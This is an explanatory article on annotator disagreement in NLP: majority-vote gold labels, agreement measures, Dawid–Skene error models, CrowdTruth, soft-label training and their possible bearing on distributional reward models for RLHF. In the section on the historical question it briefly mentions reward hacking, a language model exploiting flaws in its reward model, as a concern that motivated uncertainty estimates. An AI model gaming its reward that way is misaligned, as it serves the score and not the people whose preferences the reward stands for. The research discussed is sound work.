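# Annotator disagreement research in NLP and the origins of distributional reward models

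## Annotators, gold labels and reward models

Annotator disagreement research is a branch of natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language. It studies what happens when several people label the same text differently. These people, called annotators, mark comments as toxic, sentences as positive or negative, and translations as good or bad, and developers use their labels to train and test software. For most of the field's history, researchers reduced the labels for each text to one. Since about 2015, a growing number have argued that the differences carry information, and have built datasets and models that keep them.

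Reward models belong to a different field, the training of language models to give responses people like. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score that stands in for human approval. Most reward models output a single number, but since 2023 some have output a distribution, meaning a range of possible scores with a probability attached to each. These distributional reward models resemble what NLP researchers studying annotator disagreement might have asked for, but it is less clear whether they descend from that research.

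### From ten votes to one label

If ten annotators read a comment from a Wikipedia discussion page, seven might call it toxic and three might not. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) collected at least ten judgments on whether each of 115,737 such comments contained a personal attack. A sister dataset covers toxicity in 159,686 comments, and Cécillon, Labatut and colleagues (2020) later reused it in *WAC*.

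An ordinary classifier needs one label per comment, usually chosen by majority vote. If seven of ten annotators call a comment toxic, it enters the dataset as "toxic". This is its gold label, which developers treat as correct when they train and grade a model. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, call this the "longstanding paradigm", and it is still in use. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), which compares language models with human annotators on web conversations, counts a news-site comment as toxic when at least half of its annotators call it toxic or very toxic. That rule marks 7.6% of the comments as toxic.

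A majority vote discards how the annotators split. Shares of 0.3 and 0.7 become 0 and 1, and a comment that six of ten people object to gets the same label as one that all ten object to. Wulczyn and colleagues suspected that such comments differ in kind. The vote also discards who dissented. When three of ten annotators disagree with the rest, they may know the slang or belong to the group under discussion. Fleisig and colleagues point out that an annotator far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but may understand the text better than the people who make up the average.

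Gold labels can also change with the panel of annotators. Suppose 70% of all possible annotators would call the comment toxic. A fresh panel of ten would then produce a toxic majority about 85% of the time. A panel of three would do so about 78% of the time, so more than one panel in five would not label the same comment toxic. Three is the fixed panel size in HateXplain, a hate speech dataset that *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) examines. A classifier trained on gold labels therefore estimates the probability that a majority of a panel objects rather than the share of people who object.

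The toxicity data from Jigsaw, a Google unit, avoid this trade-off by using the share of annotators who called a comment toxic as the final label, so four out of five gives 0.8. A share used as the training target is called a soft label.

Majority voting is defensible, though, because one of the three dissenters may have been clicking through the task for the money. Wulczyn and colleagues made every annotator pass a ten-question test and removed anyone whose accuracy on test questions fell below 70%, which excluded roughly the worst 2% of contributors. Voting improves the data if most dissent comes from carelessness, but damages it if most comes from people who read the comment properly and judged it differently.

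### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually measure disagreement before arguing about what it means. Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which annotators give the same labels to the same items. The simplest measure is the proportion of annotator pairs whose labels match. For the seven-to-three comment, 7 × 6 + 3 × 2 = 48 of the 90 ordered pairs match, so two annotators picked at random agree 53% of the time.

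Raw agreement flatters annotators when one label is rare, because two people who call nearly everything harmless will match on most comments by luck. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formula:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ stands for the observed agreement, the share of items that two annotators label alike, and $P_e$ for the share they would label alike by luck, given how often each of them uses each label. Here is a small case with 100 comments:

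| | Second annotator: toxic | Second annotator: not toxic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First annotator: toxic | 10 | 5 |
| First annotator: not toxic | 5 | 80 |

The two annotators agree on 90 of the 100 comments, so $P_o$ = 0.90. Each calls 15% of the comments toxic, so the agreement expected by chance is $P_e$ = 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If each had called half of the comments toxic and they had still agreed on 90, $P_e$ would be 0.5 and kappa 0.80.

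Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement, as one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it can be used when different people label different items. On the personal attack data, Wulczyn and colleagues got an alpha of 0.45, which they describe as in line with other crowdsourced studies of toxic behavior. Many later researchers used this data as gold, even though its alpha was far below 1, the value for perfect agreement.

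James lists vague instructions, poorly trained annotators and a subjective task as possible causes of a low agreement coefficient. All three can produce the same number, so researchers can't tell the cause from the coefficient alone.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) brought reward models into wide use. It normally starts from a language model already trained to imitate good responses written by people, and has three steps.

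The first is to collect comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one, which is much easier than writing an ideal response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answers Jacob Zuma, and another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that this may have changed since its last update. The annotator prefers the second answer.

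The second step is to fit the reward model. Developers typically take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and put in a layer that produces one number, $r(x, y)$, for prompt $x$ and response $y$. To connect scores with choices they need an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952:

$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_A) - r(x, y_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

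The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers A to B. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability rises towards 1 as A pulls ahead. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as likely as possible, which amounts to minimizing the loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)$$

over $n$ comparisons, where $y_w$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one the annotator rejected. Only differences between scores matter here. Add 100 to every score and the loss stays the same.

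The third step trains the language model itself. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of responses that score well. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, since it could otherwise drift into odd text that scores highly. Training maximizes the average reward minus $\tau$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, which measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. The constant $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty.

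Suppose ten annotators compare two responses and seven prefer A. If all ten choices enter the loss, the best-fitting gap between the Bradley–Terry scores is log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, which preserves the 70/30 split that a majority vote would discard. But the same gap fits both a population in which everyone leans mildly towards A and one in which 70% strongly want A and 30% strongly want B. Liu and colleagues note that the formula assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism. Researchers later used the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the annotator is.

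There is an older alternative. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that the perceived value of an item varies from one occasion to the next, following a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve. A person prefers A when A's value on that occasion is the higher. If the two values vary independently,

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is an item's average value, $s$ its standard deviation and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. One can rewrite Bradley–Terry in this style, with a random bump on each score, but the bumps then have the same size for every response. Thurstone's general version lets each item have its own spread.

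Some recent reward models treat both the score and the annotator's choice as random. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for putting error bars on reward models, contrasts this with the usual reading of Bradley–Terry, in which each response has a fixed score and only the annotator's choice of label is random. In the combined version, the model predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each response, the score is drawn from that Gaussian, and the difference between two draws goes through the same $\sigma$. As the standard deviations grow, the preference probability moves towards 50%. A seven-to-three split therefore fits a gap of 0.85 with no spread, but it also fits a gap of 2 with a standard deviation of roughly 2.4 on each score, and votes on a single pair of responses cannot distinguish the two cases, however many people vote.

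### Three things a spread of scores can mean

Suppose a reward model does output a spread. The number alone does not reveal what is varying.

Annotators may disagree with each other. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of bone fractures. One annotator marks it true on two separate occasions, while another, who lacks the medical knowledge, marks it false both times. This is a stable difference between the annotators. One of them is wrong in this example, but neither need be wrong on a question of taste or offence. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) coined "human label variation" for plausible variation of this sort, because "disagreement" suggests that the views cannot all hold.

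A single annotator may also be inconsistent. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, had 16 people label 50 items in each of four tasks and label them again two weeks later. People matched their own earlier answers 74.2% of the time and each other's 66.7% of the time. For offensive language, the figures were 74.4% and 68.3%.

On the offence items, annotators disagreed with each other 31.7% of the time and with themselves 25.6% of the time. If they all had the same leanings and were merely inconsistent, the two rates would be equal, so the gap reflects stable differences between people. The figures suggest that inconsistency could account for about four fifths of the apparent disagreement between annotators on these items. The sample is small, and Abercrombie and colleagues deliberately chose items on which earlier annotators had split, so the proportion may not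 hold for ordinary data. The same researchers found only 56 papers reporting self-agreement in an archive of more than 80,000. It is also hard to tell from reading an item why people disagreed on it. When two experts sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.02 to 0.47.

The last possibility is that the reward model had too little data, which is unrelated to people's opinions. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models with identical settings on identical data, then scored a response that correctly named Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster as the creators of Superman. People would have little reason to disagree about this response, yet the ten scores varied widely. Banerjee and colleagues attribute such variation mainly to limited training data and randomness in training.

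Statisticians call this last kind of uncertainty epistemic, and they call randomness that more data would not remove aleatoric. The total variance of a label does not show how much of each kind it contains. Suppose two models each predict the chance that an annotator calls a comment toxic. If both output 0.7, the variance of the label is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and all of it is aleatoric. If one outputs 0.95 and the other 0.45, the average is still 0.7 and the total variance is still 0.21, but 0.0625 of it is now epistemic because the two predictions differ.

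More data of the right kind should reduce epistemic uncertainty, but it will not make annotators agree with each other or make any one of them consistent. Separating disagreement from inconsistency requires asking the same person the same question more than once. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the spread across an ensemble of networks separately from the spread across human annotations, but the second measure combines disagreement with inconsistency. A developer can collect more data when it is sparse and average several answers from an annotator who wavers, but when people stably disagree, someone has to decide whose judgment the language model will follow.

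### The historical question

Did reward models that output distributions come from NLP's work on disagreement, from research on AI safety, or from somewhere else?

There is some evidence for tracing distributional reward models to NLP research on annotator disagreement, to RLHF research and to statistics. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, finds that NLP is moving towards models that predict distributions of labels. RLHF researchers were also concerned with reward hacking, where a language model learns to exploit flaws in the reward model, and for that purpose they mostly sought to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Thurstone's Gaussian scores are older than both fields. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) combines elements from several of these sources. It trains on soft labels built from several annotators'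 votes and includes a Bradley–Terry baseline trained on majority labels, both familiar practices in work on toxic comments. Its proposed model outputs a mean and a standard deviation, as many statistical models do. Error bars on a reward are therefore weak evidence of descent from NLP unless we know which kind of uncertainty the designers had in mind and whose work they were reading.

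## Disagreement as error, and the first objections, 1979–2015

Majority voting gives a careless annotator's labels as much weight as a careful one's. A better method came from medical statistics. When several doctors take a history from the same patient, their records can differ. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates even when nobody knows the true answers. NLP researchers later applied the method to crowdsourced labels.

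### Estimating who is wrong

Counting each annotator's mistakes requires the true labels, and weighting the votes to work out the true labels requires the annotators' error rates. Dawid and Skene guess either the labels or the error rates, use that guess to estimate the other, and alternate until the estimates settle. This is a case of expectation–maximization (EM), a general procedure for fitting models with unobserved quantities.

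Suppose three annotators label 20 comments:

| Number of comments | First annotator | Second annotator | Third annotator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | toxic | toxic | toxic |
| 9 | not toxic | not toxic | not toxic |
| 3 | not toxic | toxic | not toxic |
| 3 | not toxic | not toxic | toxic |
| 1 | not toxic | toxic | toxic |

The majority vote can serve as the first guess at the true labels. It labels five comments as toxic: the four unanimous ones and the one in the last row.

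The next step is to estimate each annotator's error rates, treating that guess as the truth. The first annotator missed one of the five toxic comments, a miss rate of 20%, and never flagged a harmless one. The second and third caught all five, but each also flagged 3 of the 15 harmless comments, a false alarm rate of 20%.

These rates give a new estimate of every label. For the comment in the last row, the score for each possible label is that label's share of all comments multiplied by each annotator's chance of answering as they did if the label is correct. The score is 0.25 × 0.2 × 1 × 1 = 0.05 for toxic and 0.75 × 1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.03 for harmless. The probability that the comment is toxic is therefore 0.05 / 0.08, or 62.5%. The other 19 labels stay the same.

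The procedure then repeats, with the disputed comment counting as 0.625 of a toxic comment and 0.375 of a harmless one. The first annotator's miss rate falls to 13.5%, and the other two annotators' false alarm rates rise to 22%. Over successive rounds, the probability that the comment is toxic drops to 46%, then 36%, then 30%, and continues towards zero. It falls even though two of the three annotators called the comment toxic, because those two over-flag. Dawid and Skene described EM as "slow but sure", and it converges slowly in this example.

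In general, let $\pi_k$ be the share of items whose true category is $k$, and $\theta_{j,k,l}$ the probability that annotator $j$ answers $l$ when the truth is $k$. If $y_{ij}$ is the label that annotator $j$ gave item $i$, the probability that the item's true category $z_i$ is $k$ is

$$P(z_i = k \mid y) \propto \pi_k \prod_{j} \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}$$

The model gives each annotator a table of error rates, so it can handle bias as well as carelessness. An annotator who answers at random has no effect on the result. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that an annotator who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, provided that not too many annotators are always wrong.

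The example also shows a weakness, since the first annotator's estimated error rate is exactly zero, based on only 20 comments. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, note that EM often produces such implausible zeros and ones. Their software instead uses a weak prior that annotators are right 60% of the time, equivalent to about eight imaginary ratings for each true category.

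### The assumption of one true label

The formula assumes that every item has one true category and that any other answer is an error, so it cannot represent a comment that is toxic to some readers and harmless to others. Pullin and colleagues aim to recover the true class "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined", which is a large qualification when annotators are judging whether a comment is offensive.

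Suppose ten annotators are each right 80% of the time, toxic and harmless comments are equally common, and seven of the ten call a comment toxic. Each toxic vote beyond the number of harmless votes multiplies the odds by four, so the four surplus votes give odds of 256 to 1. The Dawid–Skene model therefore assigns a probability of 99.6% to "toxic" being the single true label, while the soft label, the share of annotators who chose "toxic", is 0.7. If a hundred such annotators split seventy to thirty, the soft label is still 0.7, but the Dawid–Skene probability is almost exactly 1.

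High certainty from this model is weak evidence that a question has one answer. Passonneau and Carpenter used it to label the dictionary senses of 45 English words in individual sentences, with up to 25 annotators per sentence. Although trained annotators had agreed poorly on many of these words, the model gave high-certainty labels for most sentences, and the crowdsourced data cost less than half as much as the conventional approach. However, the model would also have been very certain about some sentences on which readers persistently disagreed.

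### Cheap labels against expert labels

NLP researchers needed such corrections because their labels were getting cheaper. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) tested whether untrained people could replace experts. They bought 21,690 labels for $25.82 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They had ten people label each item in five tasks: rating the emotions in headlines, rating how similar two words are, judging whether one sentence follows from another, ordering events in time, and choosing the sense of the word "president".

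The crowd's majority vote matched the gold label on 89.7% of the sentence pairs, 94% of the event pairs and 99.4% of the uses of "president". The only mismatch in the last task was in a sentence about the Egyptian president. The experts had wrongly labeled this use as the head of a company, and the annotators rejected that label nine to one.

The emotion task was harder. A single non-expert's ratings matched the experts' less well than another expert's did, but the average of four non-experts did about as well as one expert. For fear, even ten non-experts did not match one expert. The experts' ratings had an average correlation of only 0.58 with those of their fellow experts, and 0.46 for surprise, so it is less clear what counts as a good rating in this task. Snow and colleagues used the average rating as the target. They also found that on five of seven scales, a system trained on one non-expert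 label per headline beat a system trained on a single expert's labels. They guessed that a set of labels from several people dilutes each person's bias.

They also corrected for unreliable annotators with a version of the Dawid–Skene model. Instead of using EM, they measured each person's error rates on items that experts had already labelled. This raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points on sentence pairs and 3.4 on event pairs. Treating disagreement as error was useful for these tasks, where a gold label makes sense.

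### Texts with more than one reading

The early objections came from work on pronouns, verbs and parts of speech, where one might expect a right answer, rather than from work on offensive language or politics.

Poesio and Artstein (2005), in *The Reliability of Anaphoric Annotation, Reconsidered*, asked 18 students to mark what the pronouns and other noun phrases referred to in a dialogue about moving freight by rail. One speaker asks for engine E2 to go to Corning with a boxcar to pick up oranges, and adds that "while it's there it should pick up the tanker". The first "it" could be the engine or the boxcar. Unusually, the instructions let annotators mark more than one answer. Nine marked the pronoun as ambiguous, six chose the engine and three chose the boxcar.

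An ordinary annotation project would have made everyone choose one reading, and "engine" might well have been the most common choice. It would also have missed that half the students saw no ambiguity. Poesio and Artstein call it implicit ambiguity when people settle on different readings and nobody reports a problem. In the first half of the dialogue, annotators marked ambiguity in only 55 of 1,296 judgments. The researchers counted 35 judgments (2.7%) as obviously careless and attributed the remaining disagreement to genuine ambiguity. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one dialogue, and they called their count of careless judgments subjective.

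de Marneffe, Manning and Potts (2012), in *Did It Happen?*, had more data. They took 642 events from news sentences and asked ten people about each: did this happen, or will it? The seven possible answers ran from certain, probable and possible, through unknown, to the corresponding negatives. The sentences came from FactBank, an existing dataset whose annotators had instructions to ignore what they knew about the world and judge only the wording. Those annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.81.

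Ordinary readers agreed less, with a kappa of 0.53, and they often disagreed with FactBank's labels. When a company said that its chief financial officer had resigned, all ten readers took the resignation as certain. Under FactBank's rules, anything that someone merely "said" counts as unknown from the author's point of view. Among the 500 events on which at least six readers agreed, FactBank labelled 156 unknown, and readers judged 94 of those certain. The FactBank annotators had agreed with each other because they were all following a rule that ordinary readers don't use.

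For 162 of the 642 events, about 25%, two different answers each got at least three votes. One sentence reported a White House promise to do "whatever is necessary" to ensure compliance with sanctions. Five readers thought compliance probable and five thought it unknown, presumably depending on how much they trusted the White House. De Marneffe and colleagues were willing to treat nine-to-one splits as noise, but not these more even splits. The 25% figure overstates how often readers would split this way on news in general, because the study deliberately included every event that FactBank's training set marked as probable or possible.

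They then trained a standard statistical classifier on every vote separately, so each sentence appeared ten times, once with each reader's label. For this kind of model, that is equivalent to training on soft labels. The model output a probability for each of the seven answers. For one sentence about Iraqi prisoners, seven readers chose "possible" and three "probable"; the model gave these answers probabilities of 0.64 and 0.28. On 130 new sentences, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the readers' distribution and the model's was 0.81, against 1.55 for a baseline that predicted the same overall mix of answers every time. By 2012, then, NLP had a model that predicted a distribution of human judgments, more than a decade before reward models did so.

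### Putting agreement into the loss

A more modest approach keeps the gold label but changes the penalty for each mistake. In *Learning part-of-speech taggers with inter-annotator agreement loss*, Plank, Hovy and Søgaard (2014) applied this approach to part-of-speech tagging, which marks each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Plank later coined the term "human label variation".

Even linguists disagree about some part-of-speech tags. In the phrase "will you come out to the", one Twitter dataset tags "out" and "to" as adpositions (the class that includes prepositions), and another tags them as particles. Plank and colleagues had pairs of annotators tag 500 tweets without guidelines. The annotators agreed on 88% of words, and the researchers used the disagreements to estimate how often people confuse each pair of tags.

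Their tagger was a perceptron, an algorithm that adjusts its weights $w$ only when it makes a mistake. It then moves towards the features $\Phi$ of the correct tagging $y$ and away from those of its own prediction $\hat{y}$. Plank and colleagues multiplied each adjustment by a factor $\gamma$:

$$w \leftarrow w + \gamma(\hat{y}, y)\,[\Phi(x, y) - \Phi(x, \hat{y})], \qquad \gamma(\hat{y}, y) = 1 - P(\text{annotators confuse } \hat{y} \text{ and } y)$$

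If people confuse two tags with probability 0.3, mixing them up triggers 70% of the usual adjustment to the tagger. Mixing up two tags that nobody confuses triggers the full adjustment. A cruder version set $\gamma$ by how well annotators agreed on the correct tag, regardless of what the tagger had predicted, and it did much worse than the unmodified tagger on data resembling the training set.

The gains from the better version were small but fairly consistent. On three test sets from other annotation projects, accuracy rose from 82.7% to 83.6%, from 83.8% to 84.3% and from 82.7% to 83.3%. Feeding the new tags into a program that groups words into phrases improved its score by 0.2 points on one test set and 0.5 on another. For finding names of people and places, scores rose slightly on two test sets and fell slightly on one.

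The tagger still output one tag per word rather than predicting what different annotators would say, and the researchers still graded it against gold labels. But it did better on those labels after learning less from the distinctions that people find doubtful, so disagreement was useful even to someone who only wanted the standard answer.

### CrowdTruth

Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty used such findings to argue against gold labels in general. They proposed a method in *Crowd Truth* (2013) and argued for it in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), where they reject seven beliefs about annotation: that each example has one correct interpretation, that disagreement is bad, that detailed guidelines help, that one annotator per example is enough, that experts annotate better, that all examples should count equally, and that labels stay valid once collected.

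Aroyo and Welty's main evidence came from medical texts, where annotators had to choose the relation a sentence expresses between two marked terms. One sentence reports that people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus during World War II, when antibiotics were scarce. A careful reader might infer that antibiotics treat typhus, since the shortage would otherwise not matter. Annotators split between "treats" and "prevents". When a different sentence called antibiotics "the first line treatment" for typhus, everyone chose "treats". Aroyo and Welty conclude that the split measures how clearly a sentence expresses a relation, and that a program trained on such sentences should give more weight to the clearer ones.

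They also argue that stricter guidelines would remove the disagreement without improving the labels. FactBank fits that argument well.

They compared 10, 20 and 30 annotators per sentence. The overall pattern of answers was the same with 20 and 30 annotators but different with 10, and in further experiments it stabilized at about 15 annotators. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), a later account of the method, attributes the failure to capture disagreement to small panels as well as majority voting.

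Their case against experts is weaker. Averaged over 12 medical relations, the crowd was 81% accurate and the medical experts 79%. But the experts scored 31% on one vague relation, "associated with", where the crowd scored 87%. Without it, the experts average 84% and the crowd 80%. Measuring accuracy also requires a correct answer to compare against, which they deny exists. Their better argument is that experts read their own knowledge into a sentence. Given a sentence about a doctor who identified "the relationship between" hemophilia and a joint disease, experts marked hemophilia as the cause of the joint disease because they knew it to be true. The crowd did not, because the sentence does not say so.

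CrowdTruth represents disagreement with a triangle adapted from a 1923 theory of meaning. The corners are the sentence, the annotator who interprets it, and the set of available labels. Annotators may disagree because the sentence is vague, an annotator is careless, or two labels overlap too much to tell apart. Aroyo and Welty therefore score each corner separately.

To do this they turn each annotator's answer into a vector, a list with a 1 for every relation chosen and a 0 for the others, plus entries for "none" and "other". Adding up the vectors for a sentence gives its vote counts. The score for a relation $r$ is the cosine of the angle between the sentence's vector and a vector pointing purely at that relation:

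$$\text{score}(r) = \frac{n_r}{\sqrt{\sum_{q} n_{q}^2}}$$

where $n_r$ is the number of votes for $r$, and the sum runs over all the options $q$. A sentence's clarity is its highest score. If 13 annotators all choose "symptom", clarity is 1. Another sentence in the article got four votes for "other", three for "none", two each for "cause" and "symptom", and one for "associated with". Its clarity is 4/√34, or 0.69, although Aroyo and Welty print 0.61.

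Aroyo and Welty treat the score as the probability that the sentence expresses the relation, which is questionable. The leading option in that example has a score of 0.69 with only a third of the votes, and the scores of all the options add up to about 2. The scores need not add up to 1, because annotators could choose several relations, but they are well above the vote shares. The scores are better for ranking sentences by clarity, or for weighting them in training, than for estimating how many people would choose a label.

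### Where disagreement is still error

None of these researchers thought that every dissenting label should be kept. CrowdTruth also filters out bad annotators. It sets aside the least clear sentences, so that nobody is penalized for getting a difficult batch, and then compares each person's answers with everyone else's. Annotators count as low quality if they consistently disagree with the crowd and do not generally agree with any other individual. Aroyo and Welty report that these measures are more than 90% effective at identifying such people. The check on individual agreement protects a minority that shares a view only if at least two of its members are on the panel, because a lone member would look much like a spammer.

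A few careless judgments can also affect many items. The 2.7% of judgments that were careless in Poesio and Artstein's data fell on 20 of the 72 items in the first half of the dialogue. A researcher who kept every minority answer would have recorded a mistaken reading for more than a quarter of those items.

The evenly split sentences in de Marneffe and colleagues' study are harder to explain as error. All ten readers agreed on 26% of the sentences. If every reader had been equally likely to make a mistake on every sentence, that would imply each was right about 87% of the time, and three or more of the ten would be wrong on only about 12% of sentences. Yet on 25% of sentences, two answers received at least three votes each. The disagreement was concentrated in particular sentences, which a uniform rate of carelessness does not explain.

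A defender of the error view can reply that those sentences were simply difficult. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) extends the Dawid–Skene approach in this way, giving each item its own difficulty while still inferring one consensus category. That is reasonable for a blurred X-ray, where the patient either has the disease or does not. But it is unclear what the annotators would be failing to see when they disagree about the pronoun in the railway dialogue. The votes alone can't show whether a split arose because annotators missed the correct answer or because there was no single correct answer. With ten votes per item, it is also hard to be sure that the split is stable. Researchers later tested this by collecting many more labels for each item.

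## Soft labels and the evidence that disagreement persists, 2016–2021

Ten votes give only a rough estimate of how a population would split. If 70% of all possible annotators would call a comment toxic, a panel of ten will return between five and nine toxic votes 92% of the time. A panel of a hundred will return between 61 and 79 about 96% of the time. In the late 2010s researchers began buying labels at roughly the larger scale to find out whether the splits would persist, and whether a model trained on them would do better than one trained on gold labels.

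### The soft-label loss

Classifiers usually learn by minimizing cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. In soft-label training, the annotators' shares take the place of the single correct label. If a share $p_c$ of annotators chose label $c$, and the model gives that label probability $q_c$, the loss on the item is

$$L = -\sum_{c} p_c \log q_c$$

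Let $q$ be the model's probability of "toxic" for the comment that seven of ten annotators call toxic. With the soft label, the loss is −0.7 log $q$ − 0.3 log(1 − $q$). Its slope, −0.7/$q$ + 0.3/(1 − $q$), is zero only at $q$ = 0.7, where the loss is lowest. With the gold label, the loss is −log $q$, which keeps falling until $q$ = 1.

| Predicted probability of "toxic" | Soft-label loss | Gold-label loss |
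| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.357 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.105 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.010 |

The lowest possible soft-label loss on this comment is 0.611, the entropy of the votes, which measures how evenly the annotators divided. Any loss above that is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the annotators' vote shares and the model's probabilities.

If a model trained on gold labels can't tell such comments apart, it will predict a toxicity probability of about 85%, the rate at which panels of ten call them toxic. A large neural network that can memorize its training comments will predict a probability much closer to 100%.

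The soft-label loss doesn't require many votes per item, since a model can also learn each label's share of the votes from single votes on many similar items. The same applies to reward models, where the labels are "A is better" and "B is better".

### Training on human confusion

A large test of this loss came from computer vision. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, argued that a gold label is the ideal training target only if everyone who might label the image would choose the same category. They had 2,571 people sort the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten categories such as cat, dog and ship. The images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so people do mistake one category for another. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image.

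They trained eight kinds of image classifier on the soft labels and, for comparison, on the gold labels of the same images. On other CIFAR-10 images, soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5%. On a set of much less familiar images, in which a zebra counts as a horse, for example, it rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. Cross-entropy against the gold labels improved far more, from 0.7 to 0.5 on the familiar images and from 2.9 to 1.8 on the unfamiliar ones. The classifiers trained on soft labels were much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right.

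Perhaps any blurring of the labels would have done this. To find out, Peterson and colleagues took classifiers already trained on CIFAR-10 and trained them further in several ways. One alternative, mixup, blends pairs of images along with their labels. Another gives every cat the same soft label, averaged over people's votes on all the cats. These are the cross-entropies for one architecture, VGG (lower is better):

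| Further training on | Against human votes on held-out images | Against gold labels on a new set of images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gold labels | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Mixup | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| One soft label per category | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| One soft label per image | 0.34 | 0.49 |

The votes on each image clearly help a classifier predict human votes. They matter less for classifying new images correctly, where most of VGG's gain came from similarities between whole categories, such as cats and dogs. With another architecture, PyramidNet, category-level labels did better on the new images than image-level labels (0.32 against 0.35, where lower is better).

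The robustness claim concerns adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image's pixels to fool a classifier. After a simple attack, training on soft labels gave higher accuracy for five of the eight architectures, with the largest improvement from 17% to 29%, and slightly lower accuracy for two. It roughly halved cross-entropy for all eight. But a stronger attack that repeats the procedure reduced accuracy to 0% with gold labels and 1% with soft labels. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, so it can halve when a classifier makes the same mistakes with less confidence.

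A bigger limit of CIFAR-10H as evidence about disagreement is that each image has one correct label. If the photograph shows a cat, the people who chose "dog" were wrong, though their errors are useful because they reflect how the image looks. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) also trains classifiers on soft labels while assuming that each item has one true label, and tests them on items where annotators agreed. So soft labels can improve a classifier even if the dissenting annotators were simply wrong.

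### One peak or two

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether annotator disagreement is just noise. They used natural language inference (NLI), in which an annotator reads a premise and judges whether a hypothesis follows from it. If the premise is "A woman is on a beach", then "She is outside" is an entailment, "She is in her living room" is a contradiction, and "She has brown hair" is neutral.

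They took 100 pairs of sentences from each of five existing datasets and showed each pair to 50 people. People rated each pair on a slider that ran from −50 (definitely false) to 50 (definitely true) instead of choosing a label. The researchers dropped 14 people whose answers correlated poorly with everyone else's, and others who had given too few usable ratings. This left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. The researchers also rescaled each person's ratings, since some people use the ends of a slider more freely than others.

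Their test assumes that if all annotators are estimating the same true answer with random error, their ratings should form a single Gaussian peak, which will be wider for difficult pairs. If people read the sentences in two different ways, there should be two peaks. For each pair, they held out ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest, a single Gaussian and a mixture of as many Gaussians as the data required. They then compared the probability each model assigned to the held-out ratings.

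For most pairs, the mixture also had one peak, but for 20% of pairs it had a second peak holding more than a fifth of the weight. Where the two models differed, the mixture usually predicted the held-out ratings better, so the second peak was not an accident of who was in the first sample. In one such pair, the answer depended on whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. The average of two peaks can be a score that hardly anyone gave, and a wide Gaussian centered on that average would not describe the ratings much better.

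Like these fitted curves, the output of a distributional reward model is a distribution over scores. But Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted each curve to ratings they already had, whereas a reward model has to predict the distribution for a response that nobody has rated.

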